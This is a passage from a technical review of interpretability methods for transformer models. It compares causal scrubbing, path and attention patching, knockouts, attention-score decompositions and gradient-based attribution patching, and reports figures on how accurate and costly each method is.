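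Redwood had already used causal scrubbing to test the textbook account of induction, in a model of the same design with the same three heads in the same roles. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that this account recovered 35% of the loss difference. Including the average attention of the layer 0 heads raised this to 62%, and using a three-token window raised it to 76%. Letting four layer 0 heads run on the real text without restriction gave 91%, but the team was dissatisfied because this hypothesis explained so little about what those heads do. They replaced it with the claim that three of the heads act as if they attended only to the current token, which recovered 86%. Adding a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks, raised the score to 89%.

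These scores are higher than the path patching scores partly because Redwood tested only positions where the current token is one that often makes induction useful. They report that testing on all tokens lowers the recovery. Causal scrubbing also uses a different measure, usually comparing the average loss before and after the replacements, so improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others.

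Scheurer and colleagues constructed an extreme case in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023). The inputs are two random bits, and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis being tested, which is false, is that the model returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore replaces the first bit at random, but the model is still wrong half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

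The hypothesis fails when measured by the average unexplained effect (AUE). The replacement changes the first bit in half the cases, and each change raises or lowers the loss on that input by 1, so the AUE is 0.5. Replacing the whole input also gives 0.5, so the proportion explained is 0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the faithfulness score for the indirect object identification circuit is also a difference of averages, so opposite changes can cancel there too.

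Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel. If half the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger and the other half ask which is smaller, a general preference for common words helps on one half and hurts on the other. Taking a difference of averages removes the effect of that preference and leaves the effects of the parts that store facts about animals.

A co-author of causal scrubbing later commented on the post that they no longer knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%. They proposed judging an explanation by what it helps people do, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. By their account, the low scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

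### Another number or random noise

Both methods take their replacements from real inputs. Redwood justifies this by arguing that people who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much this distinction matters.

The researchers gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, and round numbers are especially likely. To find the heads that use N, the researchers took one head at a time, treated the paths through it as unimportant, and gave those paths a prompt with a different number. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise added to the number's vector. Without intervention, the next token was a number with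 probability 88.1%.

| Heads affected | Probability of a number, with noise | Probability of a number, with another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Noise in head 5.6 or 6.1 made the model less likely to continue with a number, while patching in another number made almost no difference. The team suspects that these heads help to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, whichever number it is. Patching all the heads with another number changed the prediction more than noise did, but only by changing which number the model expected. The noise experiment therefore mixes two questions, how the model recognises a range of numbers and how it chooses the upper end. The team says that nobody knows the true mechanism, so they can't prove which map of the heads is more accurate.

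*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found the same contrast in single neurons. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level on every question, so they supported the answer without carrying any detectable information about which city it was.

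### Sufficient sets and complete sets

Building the induction hypothesis took a lot of manual inspection. For the number task, the team instead tried a simple automatic search that ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their individual effects and added them to the hypothesis in that order. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovered 72.8%, and eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Head 9.1 also belongs to the greater-than circuit described earlier. The MLPs kept their real input throughout, so the result concerns only the division of work among heads.

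The score measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, so it doesn't show that the other 136 heads contribute only 2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote in which five identical components vote on the answer. If three keep the base input, they outvote the other two and the AUE is zero. Any three give this result, so ten different hypotheses score perfectly, and some pairs of them share only one component. Each hypothesis leaves out two components identical to the three it includes.

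Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat such alternatives as the OR gates described earlier. A search for small, faithful circuits keeps one route and drops the other, and which one it keeps is often a matter of chance. The team compared noising alone with a combination of noising and denoising, using circuits in GPT-2 small with equal numbers of edges. Circuits from the two methods reproduced the model about equally well, so they would have had similar sufficiency scores, but removing those from the combined search damaged the model's performance more.

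Two sets of edges can each be sufficient for a task while sharing few edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of edges that perform indirect object identification with all other edges set to zero, and penalised overlap with sets already found. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, had only 96 in common, yet with either one the model ranked the right name higher every time. They conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that coexist in normal operation.

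The accuracy scores do not fully support that conclusion. With the smaller set removed, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 edges of the larger set. The larger set may need the 96 shared edges, or it may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. In either case, its perfect score in isolation does not show that the intact model relies on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and interprets them as samples from one set of equivalent circuits.

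All of these scores are averages over a finite sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that researchers should state which inputs and interventions an average covers and give a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

independent tests for a margin of ±ε at confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, 100 tests give a margin of about ±0.14, and a margin of ±0.05 takes 738. The bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. A precise average can also conceal a few inputs on which the hypothesis fails badly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect when rare failures matter.

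Testing more samples of the same kind doesn't show whether a result holds on other text. Paths count as unimportant if their contributions are small or cancel out on the chosen data, and both conditions can change on different data. In the number experiment, the test counted head 5.6 as unimportant because every source prompt had a number before the hyphen. With an ordinary word there instead, it would probably have counted the head as important.

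## Experiments that change attention and content separately

Several research teams have patched attention patterns or value vectors separately to find out which of the two accounts for a head's effect.

Nanda tried this in 2023 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated ("John gave the bag to" or "Mary gave the bag to"). For every head and every pair of positions, Nanda used gradients to estimate how much replacing that one attention weight would change the logit difference. The resulting map has the same layout as an attention pattern, and the main connections of the important heads were easy to see. Nanda doesn't report how much of the logit difference these connections recover, so the map shows that pattern patching can find links already known from path patching, but not how much of the behaviour depends on them. It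 also leaves out heads that attend the same way on both prompts, such as the previous-token heads.

### Moving attention between two runs

Wu and colleagues provide the missing figures for looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers several times. They tested small models that follow links in a graph, and Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model fine-tuned on sentences about people handing a letter to one another. In the graph test described earlier, a pattern patch should produce the base graph's record, read at the source's position, while an output patch should produce the source run's own answer. The pattern patch gave its predicted answer in 77.8% of cases in the graph models and 71.1% in Ouro, and the output patch did so in 80.9% and 93.8%.

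A second experiment kept the input the same in both runs. The team trained a linear layer that alters the model's internal state just before a loop, so that the unchanged model moves to a chosen next step. They then exchanged attention patterns between the altered ("steered") run and the normal one, while each run kept its own values:

| Run | Graph models, correct | Ouro-2.6B, correct |
|---|---|---|
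| Normal | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| Normal, with steered patterns | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| Steered, with normal patterns | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |
| Steered | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |

In Ouro, the attention patterns of sixteen heads account for almost the whole effect. Patching only the values gave no correct answers. Patching in patterns from an unrelated graph or from the wrong loop also gave none, so the result depends on these particular patterns.

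The results for the graph models are less clear-cut. Adding the steered attention patterns to the unsteered run closes 37% of the gap between the two runs, but removing them from the steered run removes 52% of the gap. If the effect of attention did not depend on the values, the two figures should be about equal. They differ partly because the second patch also removes the cross term, the part of the change that needs both new attention and new content. Accuracy is also not a linear scale, so the 15-point difference is only a rough measure of that term.

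### Queries, keys and values in a vision-language model

Gandikota and colleagues separated the functions of attention more finely, using the earlier task in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reads a letter from one of four panels. For each kind of patch, they tried all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs of inputs and ranked them by how much the patch favoured the predicted letter. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to patch together. They then measured the result on a further 500 pairs, where a set of heads that had looked good by chance on the first 200 would have done badly.

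The table gives the main results. "Source panel" means the position of the panel that answers the source question, and "base panel" means the position of the panel that answers the base question.

| Heads | Replaced from the source run | Predicted answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, at the shape word | Queries | Base letter in the shape the source asks for | 81.0% |
| 8, at the shape word | Image keys | Base letter where the source image has the base's shape | 83.1% |
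| 10, at the shape word | Queries and image keys | Base letter in the source panel | 95.0% |
| 16 "binding heads", at the shape word | Outputs | Base letter in the source panel | 85.9% |
| The same 16 | Image values | No change | 95.4% |
| 16 "relay heads", at the last token | Values from earlier tokens | Base letter in the source panel | 87.5% |
| 32 "gaze heads", at the last token | Queries | Base letter in the source panel | 74.0% |
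| The same 32 | Image values | Source letter in the base panel | 93.7% |

The output patch shows that the binding heads determine which panel the model will read, but not how they do so. The query and key patches separate the heads' two inputs, the requested shape and the layout of the image. Patching random heads from the same layers hardly ever produced the predicted answers, and in the output patch it did so in at most 0.1% of cases.

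The value patch on the binding heads changed almost nothing. The team's explanation is that these values carry the location of a panel. The base attention still selects the base panel, and the first panel is in the same place in both images, so the replacement value carries the same location as the original. On this account, the values matter even though replacing them had little effect.

The relay heads bring the chosen location from the shape word to the last token, and patching the values they read is enough to change that location. In the gaze heads, the queries determine which panel the heads attend to, and the image values supply the letter. Patching the gaze heads' output would have changed both at once and produced the source run's own answer.

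The query patch at the shape word should have moved only the request, but in 8.1% of cases it moved the answer to the source panel. The model is turning the request into a location in these layers, so some of the queries there contain part of the result. The team then ranked the heads by how much they moved the request and not the location. With this ranking, the patch needed 128 heads instead of eight, but it gave the predicted letter in 94.5% of cases and never moved the location.

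The team also compared their gaze heads with a published list of heads that other experiments had selected by where they attend. Patching the queries of the top 100 heads on that list gave the predicted letter in 64.2% of cases, against 74.0% for the 32 heads selected by patching. Patching the values gave it in 50.0% of cases for the listed heads and 93.7% for the 32, so a head that attends to the right panel does not necessarily supply the letter.

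### Cutting a link

In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the relation ("is owned by") across a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the relation lowered it most in earlier layers, while blocking the subject lowered it most in later ones. They concluded that the last position first receives information about the relation and then extracts the answer from the subject's position.

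A pattern patch would have given different information, because it misses links with the same weight on both prompts. Nanda found the same difference with a gradient estimate of the effect of setting weights to zero, which needs only one prompt. The estimate identified the important heads of the name task, but apparently also links that help the model recognise that a name should come next. A comparison between two name prompts cancels out the effect of those links.

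A knockout tests whether the model can work without the link, and the result depends on what other routes are available. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, against 99.8% when they blocked random heads. Blocking the gaze heads from attending to the image had far less effect, with the model keeping its answer in 88.2% of cases. Patching the gaze heads' queries, however, redirects the answer in 74.0% of cases, although the knockout alone would make these heads seem almost dispensable.

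This happens because the tokens between the shape word and the last token also read the letter from the image. In a knockout, they still supply the right letter. In the query patch, the gaze heads bring in a different letter, which usually overrides the one from these tokens. When the team blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers survived. When they instead blocked the image from everything except the shape word and the gaze heads at the last token, the model was still right in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads. Together, the two kinds of knockout show that the gaze heads are enough to read the letter but not necessary for it.

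Knockouts are most convincing when they cause a specific error, because a model that was merely damaged would be unlikely to make that one mistake so often. In another version of the task, several panels contain the requested shape and the model lists their letters, separated by commas. If the model keeps its place in the list by attending to what it has just written, then blocking that attention should make it repeat itself. When the team stopped the last comma from attending to the last letter, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon before the list left 99.8% of answers unchanged. On ordinary photographs, blocking attention to the object just described made the model name it again in 79.6% of cases.

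### Explaining the attention score

Anthropic's attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, as described earlier, so they show what moved between two words but not why a head connected them. Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by taking the attention score apart. They train sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream as a sum of interpretable features, each with a direction and a strength. Suppose the stream at the query position contains features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the stream at the key position contains features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Leaving out the constant scale, the score is

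score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q fᵢ · W_K gⱼ) + terms with biases and reconstruction error

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one on each side. The sum is exact as long as it includes the error terms. The researchers list the pairs by the size of their contributions.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For an edge from feature s to feature t, with directions d_s and d_t, head h contributes

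a_s a_t (d_t · W_O W_V d_s) × (the head's attention weight between the two positions)

This figure was hard to compute from their earlier graphs, because an edge could pass through heads in many layers and the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance. Placing features at every layer limits each edge to one layer of heads.

In the earlier example, where Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt", the new method finds that the heads attend to the first "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the second reason, the team chose the heads that carried most of the edge (between 3% and 10% of all heads) and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores, leaving the values they could copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names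 for aunts instead, which supports the claim that these features direct the attention.

In this test, the team needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that without the freeze, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop.

The decomposition helps even more in another example. When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". When asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Fairly similar features at "banana" feed into both answers, so a graph with fixed patterns cannot explain the difference. The decomposition shows that different heads carry the information in each case. Pairs of banana and yellow features raise the attention scores of one group of heads and lower those of another, while pairs of banana and red features do the reverse. When the team weakened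 a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same decomposition to a head that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The largest pair in the score matches the vowel sounds of the two line endings, and the largest pair in the head's output copies a line break. The head therefore works like an induction head, except that it matches sounds instead of words.

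Such lists describe single examples, and a rule drawn from them can fail on other examples. Another head attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them. The feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the score without training any features. They use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's combined query and key matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one direction for the query side (uₖ), one for the key side (vₖ) and a size σₖ. For a head in GPT-2 small there are 64 parts:

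score between positions i and j = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

On any one prompt, a few terms are large and positive, and the rest roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. They usually keep 20 or fewer, and often only two or three. Head 8.6 of the name circuit relies on about six terms. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relies mainly on one, while head 3.0, which detects identical words, relies on many.

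To trace a circuit, they measure how much each earlier head writes along the directions that remain. This takes one run per prompt and no second prompt. Starting from the three name movers, they followed the connections back on 256 prompts. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the published circuit, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. The trace also showed which heads contribute to the name movers' keys at "Mary", a step the original study left out. That contribution occurs very early in the model. Removing the signal on a connection usually lowered the logit difference, and strengthening the signal usually raised it.

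The two decompositions have different limitations. Anthropic's features come with descriptions, but reconstruction error can hide part of the explanation. Franco and Crovella's directions come straight from the model's weights and have no labels, and their trace leaves out the MLPs, the negative terms, and any head that doesn't put more than half its attention on one word. Both methods explain how an attention score arises, but measuring how much of the answer depends on attention and how much on content still requires patching each separately.

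### The part that belongs to neither

Patching attention or content alone gives a clear answer if the cross term is small. The simplest way to check is to patch the pattern, the values and the full output separately, and see whether the first two effects add up to the third.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, report all three. They give a model a set of instructions, such as rules for vegan cooking, together with a retrieved text that may contradict them, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. Across nine models, 25.7% of answers followed the instructions when the text conflicted with them, compared with 78.2% when it repeated them. In four open models, the team then ran the conflicting prompt and replaced what attention delivers at an early step of the answer with its counterpart from the supportive prompt. The score is the log-probability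 of valid answers minus that of invalid ones. The last column below is the full effect minus the two separate ones:

| Model | Full effect | Values only | Weights only | Neither alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 68.3% | 15.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 67.7% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 64.8% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 82.6% | 8.5% | 8.9% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from the values, and the table supports this. Even if the whole remainder were attributed to attention, attention's share would be at most 35%. But in every model the remainder is larger than the effect of the weights alone, so attention's share could be more than double that effect. The ranking is also less certain when the replacement covers only the retrieved text. In Gemma, the values then account for 52.4% and the weights for 17.7%, leaving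 a remainder of 29.9%. Adding that remainder to the weights would make their share almost equal to that of the values.

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the balance changes with the order of the prompt. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the other way round, followed by 50 As. They measured how the counts affected its preference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful". After finding the heads that mattered most at the last position, they patched the patterns and the content of some of them separately. A score of 1 means that the patch reproduced the whole effect of the counts, and both undershooting and overshooting lower it:

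| Order of the letters | Heads patched | Pattern only | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating, then the surplus | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

With the Bs first, content scored more than twice as high as attention. The two scores add up to 1.23, while patching the same head's full output scored 0.97, so the cross term is about −0.26 if neither patch overshot. In that case, attention accounts for 0.35 of the effect when it changes first, but only 0.09 when the content has already changed. With the Cs first, the two scores for three heads add up to 1.33, although patching the full outputs of all 12 selected heads scored only 0.76. Both attention and content matter there, but we can't tell from these scores how much each contributes.

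The prompts make a large cross term likely. In the first three orders, changing the counts replaces 100 of the 200 letters, so a head that shifts its attention will often shift it to or from a position whose content also changed.

The cross term appears to be much smaller in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how a model assembles words from several tokens. Patching the value vectors at a word's first token reproduced nearly all of the effect of three early heads, while patching their queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the content made the difference, but it does not settle how to divide the effect among the heads, because one head closed 17% of the gap alone and the other two closed 7% together, while all three closed 39%.

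An effect can therefore be attributed to attention or to content when the remainder is small compared with the difference between the two, as it is for the full prompts of Jiang and colleagues. Patching only one of them can show that it matters, but showing that the other matters less also requires reporting results for the other patch and the full patch. Without the full patch, running the pattern patch in both directions gives a partial check, as it did for the graph models.

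## What exact patching costs and how well the cheaper approximations match it

Separately patching the pattern, the values and the full output of every head in GPT-2 small takes 432 runs for each pair of prompts, which requires little compute. Patching every connection takes far more runs, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. Researchers therefore estimate most effects from gradients or search only part of the network, and use exact patches only on the candidates that remain.

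### Counting the runs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. There are 66 pairs of layers and 144 pairs of heads for each, so there are 9,504 ways to pick a sender head and a receiver head in a later layer. Counting the receiver's queries, keys and values separately gives 28,512 edges. Including the token embeddings, the MLPs and the logits brings the total to 32,491.

An edge carries information within one position, so tracing edges position by position multiplies their number by the length of the prompt. The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the length. On a prompt of T tokens, each head has T(T + 1)/2 weights, or 120 for 15 tokens and 500,500 for 1,000. Complete routes are the most numerous. In each of the 12 layers, a route passes through one of the 12 heads or skips the layer, so there are 13¹² routes from the input to the logits, before counting positions,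 MLPs or the three kinds of head input.

The last column below assumes one pair of prompts and 100 runs per second:

| What is patched in GPT-2 small | Patches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | 144 | 1.4 seconds |
| Head outputs at each of 15 positions | 2,160 | 22 seconds |
| Single attention weights, 15 tokens | 17,280 | 3 minutes |
| Edges between heads | 28,512 | 5 minutes |
| Edges between heads at each of 15 positions | 427,680 | 71 minutes |
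| Single attention weights, 1,000 tokens | 72,072,000 | 8 days |
| Complete routes through the heads | 23 trillion | 7,400 years |

Patching the edges takes five minutes for one pair of prompts, so averaging over 200 pairs takes 16 hours. Larger models take even longer. The vision-language model described earlier has 1,152 heads in 36 layers, eight times as many heads as GPT-2 small. If each head has its own queries, keys and values, the model has 68 times as many edges between heads.

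*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) reports that path patching takes four runs per edge, but an experimenter can reuse most of them. The base and source runs serve every edge, and one run with an altered sender gives the inputs of all later receivers, because the other heads stay frozen. Only the final run is specific to one edge, so the total is close to one run per edge, the figure that *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives.

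### One backward pass for every edge

Nanda developed attribution patching while working at Anthropic. The method assumes that the score, such as the logit difference, responds in a straight line to small changes in an activation. The slope of that line is the gradient, and a backward pass computes it for every activation in the model at once, at roughly the cost of two ordinary forward passes. For a component with activation a, the estimated effect of a patch is

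(a on source − a on base) · (gradient of the score with respect to a, on base)

For an edge, it is

(sender's output on source − sender's output on base) · (gradient of the score with respect to the receiver's input)

This gradient includes only the influence that passes through the chosen receiver, as if the receiver had its own copy of the residual stream. It therefore estimates the effect of the strict edge patch, in which no component between sender and receiver responds to the change. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond, so comparing the estimate with their procedure would mix approximation error with a difference in definition.

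The first vector depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute all the vectors. A matrix multiplication then scores every edge. The scores of the edges into a receiver, including the edge from the token embeddings, sum exactly to the receiver's own score, whereas the effects measured by exact patching do not add up this way.

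For the attention weight between destination i and position j, the estimate is

(A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) × (gᵢ · W_O vⱼ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output at i. This suits the method well, because the head's output really is linear in its weights, so all the error comes from later components. Summing the estimates over a row approximates a patch of the whole row, and any constant that the value vectors share cancels in the sum.

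In GPT-2 XL, patching each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, or 30,000 times less. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position. For edges, multiplying the vectors also becomes computationally demanding. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in AtP* that in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this multiplication already takes more compute than producing the vectors.

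### Where a straight line fails

The small network from the discussion of path patching shows what can go wrong. In that network, h feeds r directly and through p, r can't fall below zero, and the output y is r + h. With h = 1 on the base input and 0 on the source, the exact effects and two kinds of estimate are:

| Path patched | Exact fall in y | Gradient at the base | Gradient averaged from base to source |
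|---|---|---|---|
| h to r directly | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| h to r through p | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| h to y directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Using the gradient at the base, the estimated fall in y from the full patch is 4, twice the true value, because the estimate extends r's slope past the point where r reaches zero. In the other direction, with h = 0 as the base, r starts on its flat part, where its gradient is zero. Both routes through r then score zero, and the estimated rise in y from the full patch is 1, while the true rise is 2.

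The last column shows the idea behind EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, a score based on one gradient is unreliable wherever that gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters. EAP-IG moves from one input to the other in m steps and averages the gradients from each step, so it needs m backward passes instead of one. In the example, it gets the full patch right in both directions, but its scores for the separate paths don't estimate the effect of patching each path alone. Because all activations move together, the method divides the total effect among the paths, and the direct route into r gets 0.33 although cutting it alone lowers y by 1. Researchers should therefore expect EAP-IG scores to differ from the results of single edge patches even when the averaging is perfect.

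The choice of score can also make the gradient zero. Some researchers score a patch by the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched probabilities are from the unpatched ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that this divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched model, so every gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at points away from the unpatched model. However, *Beyond Patching* warns that the KL divergence ignores whether a change favours the right answer, and that EAP-IG can then omit components that matter because they work against that answer.

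### Saturated attention and opposing routes

Softmax also has flat regions. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 below the second's on the base input and 5 above it on the source input. The weight on the first position rises from 0.007 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at the base, so extending its slope predicts a rise of only 0.07, about 15 times too little. If the two scores are equal on the base input and the source scores stay the same, the method overestimates the rise by a factor of 2.5. Nanda considers overestimates less serious than underestimates, because an exact patch will expose them, while nobody may check a component that wrongly appears unimportant.

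Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the softmax exactly. For a query, they combine the source run's query with the base run's keys, work out the new attention weights and apply gradients only from that point on:

estimate = Σⱼ (recomputed Aⱼ − base Aⱼ) × (gradient of the score with respect to Aⱼ)

The correction for keys is similar to the one for queries, and correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a Pythia-12B prompt that asks for a city's country, many of the attention nodes that plain attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and the correction accounted for most of the improvement there.

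The second correction from Kramár and colleagues deals with routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 5.35 directly and lowers it by 4.35 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 20%, the estimated total becomes 0.13 and the neuron drops far down the ranking. Two of the neurons whose rankings Kramár and colleagues restored had direct effects of 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effect. The correction repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. An error is then unlikely to bring the estimate close to zero in every pass.

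The method with both corrections is called AtP*. The team tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting how many runs it took to find and confirm the components with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that patched components in random subsets or blocks, and the corrections reduced the number of important components it missed. It did only slightly worse on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. The tests measured how well the estimates ranked components, not how closely they matched the size of the exact effects, and did not cover edges. On the name task, AtP* did noticeably worse for denoising than for noising, which the team could not explain.

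For edges, Kramár and colleagues worked out how much computation is needed but ran no tests. Recomputing the softmax for each edge into a query or key multiplies the computation for that edge by about 8 on a 15-token prompt and, with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, by about 106 on a 1,000-token prompt. They advise leaving out the repeated backward passes because opposing routes already appear as separate edges.

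Effects at different positions can also cancel. If an edge raises the score by 0.5 at one word and lowers it by 0.5 at another, summing over positions gives zero. In 2025, Tal Haklay and colleagues extended edge attribution patching to score edges separately at each position, including the edges through which a head carries information between positions. Because sentences differ in length, the researchers grouped words by role, such as "the subject" or "the second name", and compared the same role across prompts.

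### Layer normalisation and later layers

Layer normalisation causes errors in the gradient approximation when a patch replaces most of the residual stream. Take a stream of two numbers, (1, 0) on the base input and (0, 1) on the source, and a simplified normalisation that rescales each vector to length 1. The patch turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but the gradient predicts (1, 1). It misses the fall in the first number because a small change along the stream's own direction disappears when the vector is rescaled. Holding the scale fixed during the backward pass, as Nanda suggests, gives the right answer here. According to the geometric analysis by Kramár and colleagues, this improves the estimate when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart and often worsens it when they are close, so it suits patches to the whole stream better than patches to single heads.

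Layer normalisation may not be the main source of attribution patching's error, though. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the standard GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. Attribution patching of the residual stream was no more accurate in the fine-tuned version, which suggests that the error comes from the model's other nonlinear parts.

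Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error in the layers after the patched component. They add the next term of the Taylor series to the estimate:

effect ≈ Δ·g + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse.

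Exact and estimated patches of a single activation both miss joint effects, such as the combined effect of the name movers' queries and keys, even if the estimate accounts for curvature perfectly. Attribution patching can still help if the researcher first patches either the queries or the keys exactly and then computes gradients in the patched model.

### Measured agreement

In Nanda's test on the name task in GPT-2 small, estimates matched exact patches well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They matched poorly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, which seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. A smooth approximation is unlikely to work for that MLP because there is no gradual path from one word to another.

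The only direct comparison of edge estimates with exact edge patches found large errors, although single edges should be easier to approximate because each is a small part of the stream. Syed and colleagues made the comparison in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggests that they were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off between the base value and the source value, as r does in the small network. Even so, keeping the highest-scoring edges recovered published circuits better than an exact search on two of three tasks. This is possible because large errors in size can leave the ranking mostly intact if most edges have almost no effect.

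Agreement also varies between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots from images and text. In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97. In π0.5, changing direction words had the largest estimated positive effect of all the changes tested under attribution patching, but the effect measured by exact patching was negative.

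Zhang and Wang ran the broadest comparison, with 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they calculated the average error as a share of the full range of effects. The last column gives the error after a second-order correction in five steps:

| Model and task | Plain estimate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
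| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 56.9% |

Estimates were much better on the name task than on facts. The prompts may explain part of this gap, because the name task swapped one name for another while the factual task replaced a token at random. The correction did little for facts. In the smaller models, where the team had enough compute to average gradients along each head's own patch, that method ended with almost the same errors on facts as the correction. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so something other than smooth curvature may cause most of the error.

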